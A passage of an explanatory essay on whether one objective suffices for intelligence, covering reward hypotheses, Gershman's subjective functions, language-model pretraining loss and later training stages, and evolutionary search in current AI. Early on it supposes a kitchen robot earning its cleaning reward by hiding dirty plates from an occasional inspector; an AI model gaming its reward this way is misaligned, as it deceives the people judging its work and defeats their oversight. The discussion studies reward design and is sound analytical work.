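Most people would want the balanced robot, but no weighted average of the two columns ranks it first. With equal weights it scores 4 and the others score 5, and any other weights raise the score of one of the extremes. Scoring each robot by the lower of its two numbers does rank the balanced one first, so a single score can express this preference if the designer knows how to combine the columns. Lessin and colleagues had to make a similar change when their virtual creatures ignored the difference between dangerous and vulnerable targets. The objection matters a great deal for making AI safe, but less for whether a single reward can produce intelligence, because a reward can leave out much of what people care about and still be hard to earn.

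The environment is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. If the squirrel lived in a cage with a bowl that was always full, the same reward would produce an animal that sits by the bowl. Silver and colleagues would agree, since they write of simple rewards in complex environments, but then the reward is enough only in combination with the environment. Their kitchen robot could also earn its reward without cleaning. If a person judged cleanliness by occasional inspection, as they suggest might happen, hiding the dirty plates would earn as much as washing them. The designer therefore has to build a world in which intelligence is the easiest way to get the reward, and doing that involves most of the difficulty that leplen pointed out in writing a fitness function.

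Even a perfect reward in a perfect world does not guarantee that a search will succeed in reasonable time. Under the needle function from the bit-string problems, an agent that maximises the reward does find the goal, but no algorithm can do so quickly. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that maximises reward successfully, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They separately conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would become generally intelligent, and an engineer would need this conjecture to be true. They also write that learning over long stretches of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, and so concede much of the case against fitness functions that reward only the goal.

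An agent also cannot learn everything in time. Silver and colleagues point out that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any experience of lions. Natural selection gave the gazelle what it needed at birth, and a designer has to find some way to give an artificial agent the equivalent.

### Agents that set their own goals

Gershman (2025) suspects in *Subjective functions* that the search for one ultimate objective is a mistake. People are good at inventing new goals as they go along, and Gershman thinks this may be an important part of human-like intelligence. Gershman considers the argument that all biological intelligence came from natural selection reasonable, but thinks that in practice it doesn't help much in finding out how intelligent behaviour works.

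Gershman's agent chooses a goal, gets a reward of 1 when it reaches that goal, and then chooses another. To choose well, it needs a rule for comparing goals, and Gershman calls such a rule a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state. The one Gershman studies is expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

Here V is the future reward the agent can really expect from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. With invented numbers, three goals might look like this:

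| Goal | Real expected reward, V | Agent's estimate, V̂ | Expected prediction error, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a new maze | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cross a familiar maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Walk through a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the new maze. As it learns, its estimate rises to 0.7 and the error falls to zero, so the agent moves on. An agent that maximised V alone would cross the familiar maze forever. Like POET's filter, the rule favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. The rule is also hard to cheat, because an agent that decided to find everything rewarding would soon expect the reward, and the error would vanish. But the agent has to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects, which is hard for goals it has never tried.

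Much of Gershman's evidence comes from psychology. People often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even when the rising series adds up to less, which makes sense if they value doing better than they expected.

But the formula for U never changes, so one fixed rule generates many goals, much as a single survival rule in Habitats generates many reward functions. Gershman acknowledges that including the agent's internal state among the inputs turns the whole arrangement into an ordinary problem with one reward. The same method turned a schedule of stages into a single function. The practical advantage of Gershman's version is that, once the agent has fixed its goal, it has a simpler problem to solve at any moment.

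### How one loss produced broad ability

Language models are the most important test of single objectives so far, because developers first train them on one narrow-looking task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", so a probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

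Researchers made little progress with prediction in the 1960s, when the machine they evolved to recognise primes always answered "not prime". This was partly because of the scoring. About 23 percent of the numbers from 1 to 202 are prime. A machine could learn that even numbers above 2 are never prime, but this wouldn't help it get more right answers. About 55 percent of the odd numbers aren't prime either, so "not prime" would still be the best guess every time.

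A loss based on probabilities rewards a machine for discovering that no even number above 2 is prime. A machine that gives every number a 23 percent chance of being prime has an average loss of about 0.54. One that gives odd numbers a 45 percent chance and classifies the even numbers correctly has a loss of about 0.34. Learning about multiples of 3 would lower the loss further. Each piece of partial knowledge is rewarded, as each correct bit is under OneMax.

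Ordinary text contains a huge range of such pieces. Spelling and punctuation are easy to predict, the capital of France is harder, and the next line of a proof is harder still. This resembles the fixed exam, with its questions from trivial to very hard, except that nobody had to write the questions or put them in order. Once a model has learned to spell, most of its remaining loss comes from other things, so training automatically shifts towards those. Gradient descent also extracts much more information from each batch of text than selection could.

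*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the strongest version of this case. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because good predictions allow us to store the text in fewer bits.

### OpenAI's record

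To support the claim, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have finished pretraining but had no further training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the losses, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

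These differences look small because the losses are averages of logarithms. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent. Most tokens are easy for both models, so the improvement presumably comes mostly from the hard ones.

Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All were tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

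A score this simple still tracks ability after several generations of models, which is good evidence for the single-objective reading. The sudden acceleration is less informative. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once. On that account, the steep fall is partly due to OpenAI catching up. Neither explanation is much evidence about whether prediction is enough, because in both cases the objective stayed the same while people improved everything else.

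### What the later stages add

Developers don't stop at prediction. A base model that receives a question may continue with an answer, or with five more questions, since both occur in its training text. So the developers train it further, usually in roughly this order:

| Stage | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token of a very large collection of text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Predicting the next token of well-chosen example answers |
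| Reinforcement learning | Answers that people or other models prefer, or that pass a check, such as a correct solution or working code |

Each stage starts with the network the last one produced, so this is staged training with a short, hand-written schedule. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

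oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports some of Anthropic's figures, which set pretraining loss beside a capability index that combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

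Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues from OpenAI's record that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of working before they answer.

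The most useful estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points per year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points per year gained by the best models with public weights, so better prediction does not explain all of the progress. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. The gain at fixed loss also includes every improvement outside pretraining, such as longer reasoning, so it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

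A low loss isn't strictly necessary for ability. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on normal text but can still be arbitrarily capable. A model can also have a low loss without being correspondingly capable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses broke their trend in 2026 while two capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output.

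Still, the later stages depend heavily on the earlier one. Suppose reinforcement learning started with a network with random parameters and gave a reward of 1 for a correct ten-token answer. With 100,000 possible tokens, a random attempt would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ tries, which is the needle problem again. If pretraining raises the success rate to 1 percent, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one success, and learning can start. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. Pretraining matters because it ends close enough to the target, which Chatterjee and colleagues also found to matter in their searches on flat landscapes.

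### What the text contributes

A more basic objection is that language models learn mostly from text written by people, who were already intelligent. Human intelligence had evolved, and culture had added to it for thousands of years, before any model was trained. The text contains proofs, arguments, plans, jokes and corrections of earlier mistakes. A model that learns to predict a proof is learning from a worked example of reasoning, whereas the first nervous systems evolved without such examples.

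Seen this way, next-token prediction succeeded at transferring intelligence, but it is weak evidence that a single objective can create intelligence from nothing. The model's abilities also depend on its training text, just as the squirrel's depend on its environment. With the same loss, a predictor trained on random digits would learn nothing, and one trained on a century of thermometer readings would probably learn a good deal about weather and little else.

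Defenders of the single objective can reasonably reply that every learner needs an environment, and that the text models train on is an unusually good one that an engineer has no reason to discard. Models can also do more than repeat that text, since some have produced new results in mathematics. But those models had presumably been through reinforcement learning as well, so their results don't show what training on prediction alone can do.

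The origin of the ability hardly matters to someone who wants to use AI, but it matters a great deal for evolving intelligence in a simulated world, because the creatures there have no existing writing to learn from.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Ivanov's method separates pretraining from what comes after it, but both the single-objective reading and its rival allow for some contribution from each. Several experiments would be more decisive:

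- **Change the data and keep the loss.** Train the same kind of network on equally large recordings of things that no person made, such as weather or animal movements, then test it on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. Broad ability would be strong evidence for the objective. If ability appeared only with human text, the text was probably doing most of the work.
- **Remove a subject.** Delete everything about, say, probability from the training text and see whether the model works it out when a problem needs it. Traces of a subject turn up in odd places, so the deletion would be difficult to do thoroughly.
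- **Remove the first stage.** Give the whole computing budget to reinforcement learning from random parameters. If this failed, it would confirm that a checkable goal needs preparation, though not that the preparation has to be human text.
- **Remove the order.** Reward prediction and correct answers together from the start, with fixed weights and the same total computation. If this matched the usual sequence, the stages would be a convenience.

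Most of the staged evolution studies also lacked the last experiment. A fixed mixture would probably waste some effort early on, because an untrained network would almost never earn the reward for correct answers. But a bit-string search that rewarded finished blocks in any order took only about 2.3 times as long as one that followed a schedule, so the waste might be tolerable.

AlphaZero is a partial answer to the question about data. It started without any human games and became stronger than any person at Go, with one reward throughout. But Go's rules fit in a few lines of code and a simulator can play millions of games with little computation, while nobody has a simulator like that for general intelligence.

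### Where developers use evolution now

AI developers use evolutionary search, but they usually start from models already trained by gradient descent. Three examples from 2025 differ in what they vary. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite computer programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own software, and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects agents by lineage. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models directly.

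| System | What varies | Fitness function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code for a particular problem | Automatic tests that the user supplies | A way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a fixed language model | Share of coding tasks solved | From 20 to 50 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench |
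| Evolution strategies for fine-tuning | All the parameters of a language model | Correct answers, mainly on a number puzzle | Better results than standard reinforcement learning methods on that puzzle |

In AlphaEvolve, language models replace random mutation. A random change to a program usually breaks it, while a model trained on a lot of code tends to propose changes that at least make sense. The matrix result improved on a method from 1969, and Google also used the system to schedule work in its data centres, recovering about 0.7 percent of its computing capacity. AlphaEvolve's designers found that scoring programs on several measures often gave better results even on the one measure they cared about. They thought this was because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples to work from.

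Users of AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch still have to write the tests. Bolouri and colleagues contrast these systems, which evolve programs against predefined evaluators, with Habitats, which evolves the objectives themselves. It is easier to check that a program multiplies matrices correctly than that it reasons well about any subject.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents and sometimes breeds from weak ones, so a weak agent can still be a stepping stone to a better one. Its agents added better tools for editing files and for comparing several attempted solutions. The language model that supplied their intelligence stayed the same, so evolution improved only how the agents used that intelligence.

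Fine-tuning with evolution strategies is perhaps the most surprising of the three. As in Nisioti and colleagues' control tasks, the method moves a network toward the better of its slightly altered copies, following this rule:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × random change)

At each step, the Cognizant researchers scored only about 30 altered copies of a model with billions of parameters, counting worse-than-average scores as negative. When Paul Christiano estimated how much computation gradients save, he assumed that a search without them has to test parameters more or less one at a time. On that assumption, 30 copies would be far too few. A plausible explanation for the method's success is that a pretrained model already contains most of what the task needs, so many different small changes would improve it. If that is right, its success is better evidence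 about pretraining than about evolution, and the method would fail on a network with random parameters.

### Is evolution a good model of how people build AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 against using evolution as a model for how people will build general intelligence. In that model, an outer search such as natural selection finds an inner learning algorithm such as the human brain, and whoever runs the search need not understand the result. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and then have it learn about the world from data. On this view, a genome is more like a programmer's code than the starting point of a search.

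Part of Byrnes's evidence is that people invented the well-known learning algorithms, including common image-recognition networks and reinforcement learning methods. Byrnes also thinks that a search from scratch would be very inefficient. The outer algorithm must build a good learner bit by bit, and the learner must then build up an understanding of the world, so developers would in effect have to solve the hard problem twice. The learner might also run slowly. For example, a network with no built-in way to look ahead through a game might have to imitate one in a roundabout way.

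The writer gwern replied in the comments that this was close to a straw man, because it ignored Clune's AI-generating algorithms, work on evolving learning algorithms, and populations of competing game players. In gwern's view it also ignored the "bitter lesson", from an essay by Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that depend on human knowledge. gwern's strongest example was a study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search produced temporal-difference learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes had written as if this sort of thing doesn't happen.

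Byrnes answered that the researchers had designed the search so that it could express temporal-difference learning. Byrnes estimated that the evolved part held at most 104 bits of information, inside what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code. Byrnes also read the bitter lesson differently, as advice against writing down facts about the world by hand, not against inventing learning algorithms.

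*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025), a later and smaller study, fits Byrnes's description well. It evolved the rule that gradient descent uses to turn its calculations into changes to a network. The search ran for 50 generations of 50 candidates, each combining up to four of seven building blocks that people had already invented. The first generation included Adam, one of the most widely used rules. The winner was essentially Adam with an extra term and different settings, and it scored 0.895 against Adam's 0.872. That comparison favors the winner, because Marfinetz ran the search only once and compared the rules on the same three image datasets that had guided selection.

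Byrnes describes current practice more accurately in this exchange. People designed the architecture of language models, the loss and the order of the training stages, and evolutionary search has mostly refined parts of systems that already worked. But other commenters raised the harder case of GPT-3, which could do a new task after reading a few examples, without any change to its parameters. Nobody programmed that ability or added a term for it to the loss. It came from training on next-token prediction, which looks rather like an outer search producing an inner learner.

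Whether this counts against Byrnes depends on how one defines a learning algorithm. Byrnes doubted that a model like GPT-3 could become generally intelligent without some way to keep updating itself. One commenter replied that the inner learner might eventually change the network's parameters too. Another thought the slow progress on fully automatic search was a reason to expect it to need more computation, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of the 10²⁸ that had seemed enough, but not to expect it to fail.
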